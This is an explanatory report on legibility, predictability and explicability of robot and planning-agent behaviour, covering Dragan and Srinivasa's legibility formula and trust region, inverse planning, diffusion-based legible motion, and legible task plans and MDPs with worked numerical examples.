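# Explicability, legibility and predictability of an AI agent's behaviour

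## The agent, the observer and what the observer believes

Explicability, legibility and predictability are properties of an agent's behaviour that depend on an observer, the person watching the agent. The agent is usually a robot, but the definitions fit any software that acts step by step. The observer infers from the agent's actions what it is trying to achieve, how it will continue and what it is able to do. An agent that can estimate these inferences can choose its actions partly to influence them, and researchers in robotics and automated planning have developed several methods for this.

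*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) uses the running example of a robot that clears a table together with a person. Suppose a green and a red object stand near each other and the robot reaches for the green one. The reach is explicable if the person expects this robot to move that way when it fetches the green object. It is legible if the person can tell early on that the robot is reaching for the green object and not the red one. It is predictable if the person can foresee the rest of the movement after seeing the beginning. Most people would expect the hand to move straight toward the green object, but at first that movement fits either object. The person could identify the target sooner if the hand swung wide of the red object, though this would look a little odd.

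### Where the words come from

The distinction between legible and predictable motion dates from March 2013, when *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) argued that the two properties are different and often contradict each other. Roboticists had often described legibility as a result of expected, unsurprising motion. Dragan and Srinivasa later illustrated the difference with handwriting: people write legibly with some effort, for a reader, and write predictably when they fall back on habit, as in a diary. In these papers, a motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect.

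That work concerned motion planning, the search for a continuous path for an arm or a vehicle. In task planning, the agent instead picks a sequence of separate actions, such as loading a box, carrying it and unloading it. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015) extended the question to task planning and introduced explicability in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*. They also noted that legibility in the motion papers was analogous to what they called predictability, so "predictability" now had two meanings.

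*Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) proposes a taxonomy that sorts the terms by what the observer already knows and what is still uncertain. When the observer knows the goal, explicability concerns how close the plan comes to the observer's expectations, and predictability concerns how few ways of finishing are left. When the observer does not know the goal, legibility, also called "transparent planning", concerns how few candidate goals are left. On these definitions the 2013 notion of predictable motion is closer to explicability, although the taxonomy classes the 2013 paper under predictability. The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) keeps the scheme but widens legibility from uncertainty about goals to uncertainty about any part of the agent's make-up.

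### Plans, costs and two models

All of these definitions rest on the idea of a planning problem. In the notation of Sreedharan and colleagues it has five parts:

- a set of facts that can be true or false, so that a state of the world is a list of the facts that hold at that moment;
- a set of actions, each with preconditions (facts that must hold before the agent can act), facts that the action makes true and facts that it makes false;
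- a starting state;
- a goal, which names some facts that must hold at the end and leaves the others open;
- a cost for each action, always a positive number.

Picking up a cup, for instance, requires that the cup is on the table and the hand is empty. Afterwards the hand holds the cup, and both preconditions are false. A plan is a sequence of actions, and it is valid if it leads from the starting state to a state that satisfies the goal. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. A valid plan is optimal if no other valid plan costs less. In motion planning, the plan is a trajectory instead of a sequence of actions, and its cost can be its length.

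An observer can rarely judge a whole plan at once. The part seen so far is the prefix, and any way of continuing from there to the end is a completion. A prefix may have one completion, many, or none that makes sense to the observer.

The agent plans with its own model, M^R, which contains its actual actions, costs, starting state and goal. The observer's beliefs about these things form a second model, M_h^R, where h stands for the human observer. The two models may differ, so a plan that is good in M^R can be poor in M_h^R. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to darken a room and can adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the light bulbs. If the robot has trouble moving about, breaking the bulbs may be its lowest-cost plan, but a person who does not know about the trouble will be baffled. In a milder example from Chakraborti and colleagues, a robot takes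 a detour because its protruding arm might hit the wall on the direct path, and an observer who has not thought about the arm sees no reason for the detour.

The models can also differ because of the observer's eyesight and planning ability, which Chakraborti and colleagues say an agent has to allow for. A person at the far end of a room may be unable to tell two actions apart. The formalism handles this with an observation function, which assigns a token to each action and its resulting state. If two actions produce the same token, the observer cannot distinguish them. A person who is bad at working out routes may expect a plan that is far from optimal, even with all the facts right. When the observer is unsure of the goal, M_h^R becomes a set of candidate models that differ only in the goal.

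M_h^R describes the robot as the person sees it. It is easy to confuse with a model of the human, which describes what the person can do and intends to do. Earlier work on "human-aware" planning needed a model of the human so that the robot could keep out of the way or help. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) describes the person's view of the robot in terms of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others. The observer has a first-order theory, such as "the robot's goal is the green object". The robot needs a second-order theory, which is an estimate of what the observer thinks the robot's goal is.

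The estimate is hard to get because people seldom spell out their expectations. For motion, Chakraborti and colleagues point out that one can reasonably assume people expect short paths. Task planning has no such default. Some researchers have learned the observer's expectations from people's feedback on sample plans, while others have assumed that M_h^R and M^R are identical. Assuming they are identical makes the mathematics much simpler, but it excludes the cases, like the broken light bulbs, that made explicability seem necessary.

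### From actions to goals and back

Psychologists studied how observers interpret behaviour for years before roboticists did. Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, distinguish two inferences that people make about one another. In action-to-goal inference, an observer sees somebody busy in a kitchen, concludes that she is making coffee, and expects a cup of coffee shortly. In goal-to-action inference, the observer knows that she wants coffee and expects her to fetch water, heat it and put coffee into something. In practice, people alternate between the two. If she reaches for the tea bags, the observer may conclude that she is making tea instead, or may suspect that she is mistaken about what is in the box. Dragan and Srinivasa based their definitions directly on this distinction, tying legibility to action-to-goal inference and predictability, in their sense of matching expectation,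 to goal-to-action inference.

An observer cannot be certain which goal an action serves, or which action a goal will lead to. Somebody who pours water from a bottle into a cup may want to fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool the cup or measure the water, and somebody who wants coffee could begin by planting a coffee bush. Csibra and Gergely describe both inferences as inverse problems, in which the evidence fits too many solutions and only a further assumption can narrow them down.

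They compare several candidates for that assumption. One is memory, where observers expect an action to have the effect it had last time. This is fast but doesn't help with an action the observer has never seen. Another is simulation, where observers ask what they would want or do in the actor's place. This assumes that the actor is built much like the observer, and robots often are not. The third, which the work on robots relies on, is the principle of rational action. Observers assume that an actor pursues its goal efficiently, given the constraints of the situation. They can then infer the actor's goal from what its action would efficiently achieve, or start from a known goal and infer the efficient way to reach it.

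According to the infant studies that Csibra and Gergely review, babies apply the principle to people, hands, puppets, robots and even geometric shapes on a screen. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use it for machines. But the principle gives valid answers only when the actor is roughly efficient and the observer knows what constrains it. The robot that breaks light bulbs is roughly efficient, but its observer doesn't know its constraints.

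### Inverse planning and noisy rationality

Planning goes from a goal to actions. Inverse planning runs the same calculation backwards, from observed actions to the goal that best accounts for them. It needs a figure for how probable each plan is under each goal, and the strict version of the rational-action principle supplies a useless one: the cheapest plan has all the probability, so the smallest wobble in a robot's hand would rule out every goal at once. The usual remedy is noisy rationality. An agent may take any plan, but the probability of a plan falls exponentially with its cost:

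P(plan | goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost of plan)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing by the sum of the same expression over all plans that reach the goal gives the actual probabilities. The number β sets how strictly the observer expects efficiency. At β = 0 every plan is equally likely, and as β grows the lowest-cost plan gets nearly all the probability. A plan that costs two units more than another is about 7.4 times less probable at β = 1 and about 2.7 times less probable at β = 0.5. Dragan and Srinivasa use the formula for whole trajectories with β left at 1. Persiani and Hellström instead use the ratio between the cost of the lowest-cost plan for a goal and that of the lowest-cost plan that also contains the observed actions as the exponent. With this ratio, two extra units matter less on a long journey than on a short one, whereas with the plain formula they matter equally on both.

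The probability of a prefix is the sum of the probabilities of all plans that begin with it. Bayes' rule then turns this into a belief about goals:

P(goal | prefix) ∝ P(prefix | goal) × P(goal)

The last factor is the prior, which is how likely the observer considered the goal before the agent moved. An observer with no reason to favour any candidate goal gives each one the same prior.

*Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2009) tested whether people reason in anything like this way. Sixteen participants watched a dot, introduced as an alien, move through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals. The film stopped partway and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes the wall in the middle had a gap. When the dot went round the wall instead of through the gap, participants lowered their rating for the goal that the gap would have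 helped it reach, as inverse planning implies they should.

Across all trials, a model in which the dot kept one goal throughout correlated with people's ratings at 0.82, and a model in which the goal could change along the way reached 0.97. The fixed-goal model could explain detours only as noise, and it fitted best at a low β of 0.5, compared with 2.0 for the changing-goal model. This is relevant to Dragan and Srinivasa's formulas, in which the observer also assumes a single fixed goal.

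The high correlations are also less impressive than they look, because a crude rule, that the dot is probably heading for whatever it last moved towards, reached 0.96. Inverse planning was separated from this rule by a small group of trials in which the latest step was ambiguous but the earlier path was not. In those trials, people did use the whole path. So the experiment is good evidence that observers weigh efficiency over time in a setting with a bird's-eye view, marked goals and a visible trail, none of which a kitchen or a warehouse provides.

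### The two-route example

In an example invented for this report, a robot has to reach goal B. The observer knows the map and the costs but thinks the robot may be going to A instead. At a fork, the robot can take a direct corridor, which leads to either goal at a cost of 6, or a side passage, which leads to B at a cost of 8 and to A at a cost of 12. Past the fork, the corridor has three equally short routes to B, and the side passage has only one.

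Let β be 1, and count each route as one choice, so that the three variants of the corridor do not enter separately. The probability that a robot bound for B takes the side passage is then

exp(−8) / (exp(−6) + exp(−8)) = 0.119

and for a robot bound for A it is

exp(−12) / (exp(−6) + exp(−12)) = 0.002.

| Route | Cost to A | Cost to B | Shortest ways to B past the fork | Probability if the goal is A | Probability if the goal is B |
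|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct corridor | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0.998 | 0.881 |
| Side passage | 12 | 8 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.119 |

If the three variants of the corridor were counted as three separate plans, the probability of the side passage under goal B would fall to about 0.04. With either way of counting, the observer expects a robot bound for B to take the corridor. A robot bound for A is far less likely still to take the side passage.

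## Legibility: letting an observer infer the goal early

In 2013 Dragan and colleagues defined legible motion as motion that lets an observer infer the correct goal quickly and confidently. Motion is more legible when the observer needs to see less of it to infer the goal, and when the observer assigns that goal a higher probability at that point. A movement that makes the observer sure of the wrong goal is illegible.

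Before then, roboticists had mostly worked on legibility indirectly. Dragan and Srinivasa describe robots that moved in more expected ways, kept their movements where the person could see them, or used techniques from animation, such as anticipation. With a formula for what the observer will infer, a robot can search directly for the movement that leads the observer to the right goal soonest.

### From a prefix to a belief about the goal

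The formula applies Bayes' rule, as inverse planning does, so it requires the probability of the prefix under each candidate goal. Let S be the starting position, Q the position the robot has reached, G a candidate goal and C the cost the observer expects the robot to keep low. Dragan and Srinivasa calculate the probability of the prefix in three steps.

1. The probability of the prefix under G is, as before, the weighted share of trajectories from S to G that begin with it.
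2. Under noisy rationality with β = 1, each trajectory has the weight exp(−C). Costs add up along the way, so a trajectory that begins with the prefix has the weight exp(−C[prefix]) times the weight of its completion.
3. There are infinitely many completions, and summing their weights is rarely feasible. Laplace's method, a standard approximation, replaces the sum with a constant times the weight of the cheapest completion. The same replacement works for the sum over all trajectories from S to G.

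Write V_G(Q) for the lowest cost of getting from Q to G, and V_G(S) for the lowest cost of getting there from the start. The result is

P(G | prefix) ∝ exp(−C[prefix] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)) × P(G)

The numerator contains the cost of the lowest-cost path to G that starts with the motion observed so far, and the denominator contains the cost of the lowest-cost path to G overall. The difference is how much the observed motion adds to the cost of reaching G, and the observer's belief that the robot is heading for G falls exponentially as this difference grows.

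The cost of the path so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels when the goal probabilities are normalised. This leaves exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q)), which measures how much the robot has reduced the cost of reaching each goal. It depends only on where the robot is now. If the robot's hand swings to the right and then returns to the middle, the formula gives the same belief as if it had never swung out, although a person would probably remember the swing.

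In the two-route example, the side passage involves an extra cost of 2 for a robot bound for B and 6 for a robot bound for A. With equal priors, the belief in B is

exp(−2) / (exp(−2) + exp(−6)) = 0.98

The corridor involves no extra cost for either goal, and the formula leaves the belief in B at 0.50. With only two routes, though, the sum in the third step is easy and the approximation is unnecessary. The probabilities already worked out for the corridor give

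0.881 / (0.881 + 0.998) = 0.47

The exact figure is slightly below one half because a robot bound for B had a reasonable alternative and didn't use it. For the side passage, the exact calculation also gives 0.98. Using the side passage therefore adds 2 units to the robot's route but tells the observer almost everything at the fork, where the other route would tell them practically nothing.

### Scoring a whole trajectory

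The belief changes as the robot moves, and the definition asks for the right belief early. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore average the probability of the true goal, G*, over the whole trajectory and give the early part more weight:

Legibility = ∫ P(G* | prefix up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) can be T − t, where T is the duration of the movement, so it falls steadily from T at the start to zero at the end. Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1.

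Suppose the robot in the two-route example reaches the fork halfway through its trip and takes the side passage. The observer's belief in B is 0.50 before the fork and 0.98 after it. The first half of the trip carries three quarters of the weight, so the score is 0.75 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.98 = 0.62. If the fork came after a quarter of the trip, the score would be 0.77.

### How a straight reach comes to bend

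A fork offers two options, but a hand can take infinitely many paths to an object. Dragan and Srinivasa search them by gradient ascent, which improves a trajectory through many small changes, each in the direction that raises the score fastest. The computer stores the trajectory as a list of waypoints and starts from the cheapest one, which is the predictable trajectory in the sense of the 2013 papers. Each round applies the update

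new trajectory = old trajectory + (1/η) M⁻¹ ∇Legibility

Here ∇Legibility is the gradient, which gives the best direction to move each waypoint. The number η keeps the steps small. The matrix M spreads a change at one waypoint along the rest of the trajectory, so the path stays smooth.

The cost in their examples is half the squared speed, added up over the movement. Under this cost the cheapest trajectory heads straight for the goal. If the time for the remaining movement is fixed at one unit, V_G(Q) is half the squared distance from Q to G. For two objects, the target G* and another object O, and equal priors, the gradient then reduces to a short expression:

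push at time t ∝ f(t) × P × (1 − P) × (G* − O)

P is the probability that the observer assigns to the target at time t, and G* − O is the vector from the other object to the target. Every waypoint between the two fixed ends moves along this vector, away from the other object, so the straight reach bends outward. The push is strongest where the observer is most undecided, at P = 0.5, and the factor f(t) makes it stronger early on.

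Suppose the two objects are two units apart and the hand starts on the centre line between them. When the hand is x units to the target's side of that line, the observer's belief in the target is 1 / (1 + exp(−2x)). This gives 0.50 on the line, 0.88 one unit out and 0.98 two units out. Moving straight ahead does not change the belief, because it brings the hand closer to both objects equally. If the objects were only one unit apart, the hand would have to move four units out to reach 0.98.

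Animators have long used exaggeration, one of Disney's twelve principles of animation, to make a character's intentions clear. The robot's exaggeration follows from the cost function, Bayes' rule and the weight on early evidence. Dragan stresses in *Legible Robot Motion Planning* that nobody programmed it in.

Dragan and Srinivasa found that the robot has to exaggerate more when the whole scene is smaller, because switching to the other object would then raise the cost of the trajectory only slightly. Changing f(t) moves the bulge earlier or later in the movement. When the cost function penalizes closeness to obstacles, observers expect the robot to keep its distance. A drawback of legible motion is that the trajectory can still pass much closer to an obstacle than they expect if doing so helps distinguish the two goals.

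Gradient ascent is also not guaranteed to find the best trajectory. It stops when no small change improves the trajectory, so different starting trajectories can lead to different results. Starting from the most efficient trajectory is convenient but can lead to a poor solution.

### A goal between two others

Swinging wide works because one side of the target has no other object on it. Suppose three objects stand in a row, one unit apart, and the robot wants the middle one. If the hand swings to the right, it moves away from the left object but towards the right one. With the same cost function as before, the observer gives each object a probability of one third while the hand stays on the centre line. If the hand is one unit to either side, the probability of the middle object drops to 0.24, and that of the object on that side rises to 0.67.

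Exaggeration would therefore mislead the observer. Dragan and Srinivasa likewise report that, for a middle goal, the most legible trajectory their optimiser produces is the expected one, so the observer has to wait to infer the goal. The scene limits how legible any motion can be. In a crowded scene, a robot would need another way to communicate, such as speech or gaze.

### Why the score has no ceiling

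In the two-object case the push contains the factor P × (1 − P), which becomes very small as the observer grows certain but never reaches zero. Moving the trajectory further out therefore always makes it slightly more legible, while its cost grows without limit. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) proves this for its two-goal example and describes the result as a surprise.

The two-route example shows the same problem if we add a third route, a long loop that leads to B at a cost of 20 and to A at a cost of 30. The extra costs are 14 for B and 24 for A. The loop is a poor route to either goal, but it is much worse for A, so the belief in B rises to 0.99995. A robot that maximised only the score would choose the loop over the side passage, even though the loop costs more than three times as much as the corridor.

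The formula goes wrong because it divides all the probability among the listed goals. However odd a movement is, the goal that fits it best gets nearly all of it. A person who saw a robot set off on the loop might decide that it was broken or doing something else. Later researchers added this possibility to the model as the unknown-model hypothesis, M^0.

Dragan and Srinivasa chose a simpler remedy. They let the optimiser raise the legibility score only among trajectories that are not too costly:

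C[trajectory] ≤ C_max

They call the permitted set of trajectories a trust region because they trust the formula only inside it. Their papers write the cap as β, which is unrelated to the β of noisy rationality. In the example, a cap of 7 allows only the corridor, a cap of 8 also allows the side passage, and any cap below 20 excludes the loop.

The cap changes the algorithm only once the trajectory's cost reaches C_max. The algorithm then removes from each step the part that would raise the cost, so the trajectory can still change shape without its cost rising, and a small correction undoes any overshoot. The cap keeps the robot away from movements for which the model of the observer is wrong but, as Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge, does not repair the model.

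### Testing the trust region on people

Dragan and colleagues had already found, in a study with 432 participants, that people identified the goal better from trajectories with higher legibility scores. Dragan and Srinivasa then asked how far a robot can exaggerate its motion before more exaggeration stops helping. They expected legibility to rise at first as the trust region's cap increased, then fall once the motion became too strange.

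The experiment recruited 320 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 297 responses after excluding incomplete ones and those from people who failed an attention check. Each person watched one slow, 28-second video of a dot moving towards one of two goals, and stopped it as soon as they knew which goal it was. The videos covered seven settings: the most efficient trajectory, labelled 0, and legible trajectories with a cap of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 or 320. A wrong answer scored zero, and a correct answer scored more the earlier it came.

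The cap accounted for about a fifth of the variation in scores. Every setting from 20 upwards was significantly more legible than the most efficient trajectory, and the highest average came at 40. Raising the cap beyond 40 brought no further gain, so there was no reason to let the robot move more oddly. Scores were expected to fall at high caps, but the score at 320 was not significantly lower than the score at 40.

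Dragan and Srinivasa looked at when participants stopped the videos. At the high settings, participants tended to decide either near the start or only once the dot had arrived. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how they understood the middle of the movement. A wide initial swing could show some people the goal early and confuse others until the dot reached it.

A follow-up with 90 people tested this part directly, using the settings 0, 40 and 320. Participants watched the first half of the movement, then named the goal, rated their confidence from 1 to 7 and rated how strongly they believed that the dot was heading for neither goal. The share of correct answers was higher at 40 than at 0 or 320, and so was confidence, with confident wrong answers counted against the trajectory. Belief in "neither goal" was much stronger at 320 than at 40 (p < 0.001).

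The evidence for the drop in confidence is weaker than the evidence for the "neither goal" effect. The overall test across the three settings gave p = 0.03. The later comparison that singled out the setting of 40 has a published p-value of 0.45, which would not be statistically significant. However, the t value published with it, 2.43 with 57 degrees of freedom, normally corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02, so the 0.45 is probably a misprint.

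The decline also appeared only in a follow-up that Dragan and Srinivasa designed after the main measure had failed to show it. Their reason for the new measure was sensible, but a replication would make the case stronger. The best setting, 40, is a trajectory cost in one scene with a dot and two goals, so it does not carry over to other robots or scenes. They suggest learning the cap from each user, or setting it by how ambiguous the expected trajectory is.

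### From a dot to a robot arm

The method also needs two things that are easy to get for a dot. The first is the cost C that people expect the robot to minimise. People expect a dot to go straight, but they may not expect the same of an arm with many joints, and expectations can vary from person to person. The second is V_G, the lowest cost of reaching each goal from each position. For the squared-speed cost, V_G has an exact formula, and the optimisation runs in real time even on an arm. With obstacles there is usually no such formula, so the robot has to approximate V_G.

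Dragan and Srinivasa point out that a poor approximation of V_G, the true cost of each goal, may still be good enough, as long as the errors barely affect which trajectory comes out as legible. For C, they suggest learning the cost from movements that the observer demonstrates, or letting people get used to how the robot moves. They had some early success with familiarisation, but it worked badly for less natural movements.

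### Learned generators

Researchers have recently tried to do without an explicit cost function. They use diffusion models, which are neural networks that learn to remove noise from examples. Such a network can produce a new example by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. For a robot, the examples are sequences of movements that people have demonstrated or a program has generated.

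In 2024 Bronars, Cheng and Xu, in *Legibility Diffuser*, trained a diffusion model on demonstrations that reached each goal in several different ways. At every cleaning step, the network predicts the noise three times: for the target, for the other goal and for no stated goal. The robot's program combines the predictions so that the movement shifts towards what is typical of the target and away from what is typical of the other goal. A weight w controls the strength of this shift:

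guided noise = (1 + w) × noise(target) − αw × noise(other goal) − (1 − α)w × noise(no goal)

The number α sets how the push is divided between the other goal and movements in general. The weight w shrinks as the movement goes on, much as f(t) does in the legibility score. Bronars and colleagues found this decrease essential for keeping the success rate high.

Bronars and colleagues tested the method on an arm that reaches for one of two blocks, in simulation and on a real robot. They also used a simulated kitchen in which a goal is a set of objects to move. The two candidate goals differ in only one object, so a legible robot should move that object early. The method scored significantly higher on legibility than other ways of imitating demonstrations, but the researchers calculated the scores with formulas they wrote for each task and did not use human judges.

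This method aims for the most legible movement in the data, whereas *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) makes the degree of legibility adjustable. Its system, Legibility Modulator, takes a number from −1, for the most ambiguous movement, to +1, for the most legible. One diffusion model draws a path with the requested degree of legibility, and another turns the path into robot actions.

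To train it, Shi and colleagues generated many curved paths to each goal and scored them with a simplified observer. The observer's belief in a goal increases as the robot gets closer to it, following a bell curve centred on the goal. When all goals are equally far from the start, this can give the same beliefs as Dragan and Srinivasa's formula with the squared-speed cost. Otherwise, the observer favours the nearer goal from the outset, because it leaves out the formula's comparison with the optimal path from the start to each goal.

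Shi and colleagues then ranked the paths for each goal and spread the ranks evenly from −1 to +1. They describe a setting of 0 as the most predictable movement, meaning the one that best matches expectation. But 0 is the middle of the ranking, and the ranking doesn't ensure that the expected path lies there.

Shi and colleagues tested the system on simulated two-block tasks, one in a plane and one with a robot arm in three dimensions. At the setting of +1, it was about as legible as Legibility Diffuser. For one target in the plane, the two systems scored 1.96 and 1.97 on a measure of distance from the wrong block, compared with 1.54 for a diffusion model without legibility guidance. All three systems reached the target every time. As Shi and colleagues varied the setting, the legibility of the arm's movements changed smoothly.

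In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) automated the choice between efficient and legible motion. Exaggeration wastes time and energy when the goal is already obvious, so their robot exaggerates only in ambiguous scenes. They define a scene as ambiguous if, somewhere along the efficient path, the observer's belief in the target does not exceed the belief in another goal by a set margin. As a quick substitute for this test, the robot draws an ellipse around the stretch between itself and the target, and switches to legible motion if another object lies inside.

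The method starts with an ordinary diffusion model, trained on 200 demonstrations per task and then frozen. Two small networks are added to steer it, one towards legible movement, trained on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations, and one towards efficient movement, trained on the most efficient fifth. The table gives results for a simulated arm reaching for one of two blocks. "Separation" measures how far the arm stays from the wrong block, with distance early in the movement counting more, and "efficiency" measures how short the path is. On both scales, 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest values among the training demonstrations.

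| Method | Separation, ambiguous scene | Efficiency, ambiguous scene | Separation, clear scene | Efficiency, clear scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion model | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Legibility Diffuser | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Style-conditioned model | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.80 |

In ambiguous scenes, the new method achieves somewhat less separation than Legibility Diffuser but takes much shorter paths. In clear scenes, its paths are the shortest of the three methods. The comparison uses a reimplementation of Legibility Diffuser because the original code was not available, so the figures for Legibility Diffuser depend partly on the settings chosen for the reimplementation.

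The old problem of excess recurs in their second task, in which a wheeled robot drives to one of two places in a room. In clear scenes, the rebuilt Legibility Diffuser averaged 1.06 for separation and −0.07 for efficiency, so its typical path was longer than the least efficient path in the training data. The style-conditioned model stays closer to its demonstrations, which act as a rough trust region. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues accept that this also means it will hardly ever move more legibly than the demonstrations did.

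The model also produced the exaggerated reach on a real arm in an ambiguous scene, without retraining. It took about 5 seconds to compute a movement, roughly as long as the ordinary diffusion model.

None of these three evaluations tested what people inferred from the movements. Shi et al. and Jacquet Crétides et al. both name such studies as future work. Their distance measures are a weak substitute, because the value rises whenever the robot moves further from the wrong object. Dragan and Srinivasa's trajectory with a cap of 320 would probably have scored higher on such a measure than the one with a cap of 40, although it left viewers less sure of the goal.

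## Legible plans for tasks with discrete steps and uncertain outcomes

When a robot arm reaches for one of two blocks, its distance from the wrong block is easy to measure. A robot that delivers parcels or repairs machines has no similar measure of how close a step is to a goal. Fetching a screwdriver, for example, may be a step in every job on the robot's list. The steps can often be done in different orders too, so even an observer who knows the goal may consider dozens of plans reasonable.

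The observer's model is also harder to guess for tasks than for motion. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that people's expectations about tasks can differ vastly, so a model learned from a crowd may not fit an individual observer. They add that most of this work treats the observer as a perfect planner, which few people are when a task has many interlocking steps. Most methods for legible task plans leave these problems unsolved. They fix a formula for the observer's reasoning in advance and assume that M_h^R differs from M^R only in the goal.

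### Choosing actions for a goal recogniser

A goal recogniser is a program that uses a sequence of observed actions to calculate how probable each candidate goal is. *Action Selection for Transparent Planning* (MacNally, Lipovetzky and colleagues, 2018) puts a recogniser inside a planner. The planner simulates possible action sequences, runs the recogniser on each one, and ranks highest those that quickly bring the calculated probability of the true goal close to 1. The agent carries out the first action of the best sequence, then the planner searches again.

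The recogniser compares two costs for each goal G. One is the cost of the cheapest plan that contains the observed actions O in order, and the other is the cost of the cheapest plan that does not:

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × (cost with O − cost without O)))

The published formula has the opposite sign, which would favour the goals that fit the actions worst. This is presumably a mistake, since the accompanying text describes the version above. In the two-route example, where the side passage has only one alternative, the corrected formula with β = 1 gives the same probabilities as noisy rationality, so the belief in B after the side passage is again 0.98.

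The robot does not have to make progress while it signals. MacNally and colleagues let it move away from its goal if that conveys the goal sooner, and suggest switching to an ordinary planner afterwards. The goal counts as conveyed once

P(true goal) ≥ 1/n + P(most probable other goal)

where n is the number of candidate goals. With two goals the threshold is 0.75, so a robot that takes the side passage can stop signalling at the fork. The rule is much weaker with many goals. If there are ten and the observer considers the other nine equally likely, a probability of 0.19 for the true goal is enough. A person that unsure of the goal would hardly feel informed.

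In one example from MacNally and colleagues, a robot has to spell BASH with lettered blocks, but the observer thinks it may be spelling HABS. An efficient plan for either word starts by picking up H and putting it on the table, so that move wouldn't help the observer tell which word the robot is spelling. The robot picks up S instead, which at that point is efficient only for BASH, and stacks blocks until they spell ASH on top of B. It will have to take this tower apart to finish the word. If the observer is still in doubt, the robot can remove A and put it back to repeat the signal. They compare this to an experiment in which an adult kept bumping into a closed cupboard to show a toddler that he wanted to put something inside.

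They tested the planner on 184 problems in nine domains, including logistics, a kitchen and a simplified board game. They compared it with LAMA, an established planner that simply pursues its goal, by the number of actions before the goal counted as conveyed.

They simulated three kinds of observer. The noisy observer uses the formula above. The strict observer gives a goal some probability only if the observed actions belong to an optimal plan for it. The landmark observer counts how many of the observed actions are landmarks, meaning steps that every plan for a goal must contain. The totals below are for all nine domains.

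| Simulated observer | Signalling planner faster | LAMA faster | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 141 | 1 | 42 |
| Strict | 136 | 8 | 40 |
| Landmark | 30 | 56 | 98 |

The signalling planner always used an approximation of the noisy observer in its calculations, so its success with that observer is unsurprising. In logistics it needed on average 44% as many actions as LAMA. But with the landmark observer, it lost more often than it won. It avoided necessary steps that many goals shared, and its repeated stacking and unstacking delayed the other necessary steps. MacNally and colleagues describe the planner as overfitted to observers who reason about cost.

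The strict observer has a different weakness. In the two-route example, the side passage is not the optimal route to either goal, so the strict observer would give both goals a probability of zero and could draw no conclusion. None of the three observers was a person, and MacNally and colleagues leave testing with people to future work, along with the question of whether people read the actions differently when they know that the robot is signalling.

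Persiani and Hellström have since produced legible task plans with unmodified planning software. Their approach, like MacNally's tests, suits tasks in which each action has one certain result.

### When actions can fail

When outcomes are uncertain, a fixed list of actions is not enough because the best next step depends on what has happened, such as whether a robot has dropped a block or a pedestrian has stopped halfway across the road. The standard tool for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward for each step. Its solution is a policy, a rule that selects an action in every state to maximise the expected total reward. Penalties are represented as negative rewards.

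Miura and Zilberstein (2020), in *Maximizing Plan Legibility in Stochastic Environments*, extended legibility to this setting. Their observer applies noisy rationality to each action instead of to a whole plan:

P(a | s, goal) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a, goal))

Here Q(s, a, goal) is the expected total reward if the agent takes action a now and then pursues the goal as well as possible. After seeing the agent take action a in state s and end up in s′, the observer updates the belief b in each goal by Bayes' rule:

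b′(goal) ∝ T(s, a, s′) × P(a | s, goal) × b(goal)

If the outcome probabilities are the same for every goal, T cancels. The observer then learns about the goal from the action the agent attempted, and a dropped block is not in itself evidence about the goal. An observer who sees only the outcome has to sum the right-hand side over all the actions that could have produced it.

A legible MDP is a new decision process built on top of the original one. Its state is a pair, the state of the world and the observer's current belief, and its reward is

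R = −distance(b′, b*)

where b* is the belief that gives the true goal a probability of 1. The distance can be the ordinary Euclidean one. In the two-route example, the side passage leaves the observer with beliefs of 0.02 in A and 0.98 in B, so the reward is −0.03. The corridor leaves beliefs of 0.53 and 0.47 and earns −0.75. The agent collects this reward at every step, so each step during which the observer is unsure lowers the total. That gives the agent a reason to signal early without the weight f(t) from the motion papers.

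The state has to include the observer's belief because the best action depends on it. From the same position, an agent can start the task immediately if the observer is already convinced, but should signal first if the observer is doubtful.

Miura and Zilberstein illustrate this with blocks that the robot can always pick up but drops onto the table one time in ten when it tries to stack them. The robot's goal is to spell ARMS, and the alternative goal is RAMS. The most efficient policy for either word begins by taking S off the pile. The most legible policy begins by putting R on top of A, which makes RAMS harder to complete than ARMS.

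They also note that a maximally legible policy can be arbitrarily worse at the task. In their traffic example, a car with right of way speeds up before an intersection to show an oncoming driver that it will not yield. If the car maximises only legibility, it may not slow down when the car ahead brakes.

Their remedy limits the loss at each step:

V(s) − Q(s, a) ≤ δ

V(s) is the expected total reward for the true goal under the best policy, so the left-hand side is what the agent gives up by taking action a now. In the two-route example, the agent gives up 2 units by taking the side passage and 14 by taking the long loop. Any δ of at least 2 but less than 14 allows the side passage and excludes the loop. Miura and Zilberstein chose a limit per step because a limit on the whole policy requires a calculation with a variable for every reachable pair of state and belief. However, small losses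 can add up. With δ = 2, an agent that makes ten permitted detours can lose 20 units. Dragan and Srinivasa's trust region avoids this problem by capping the cost of the whole trajectory.

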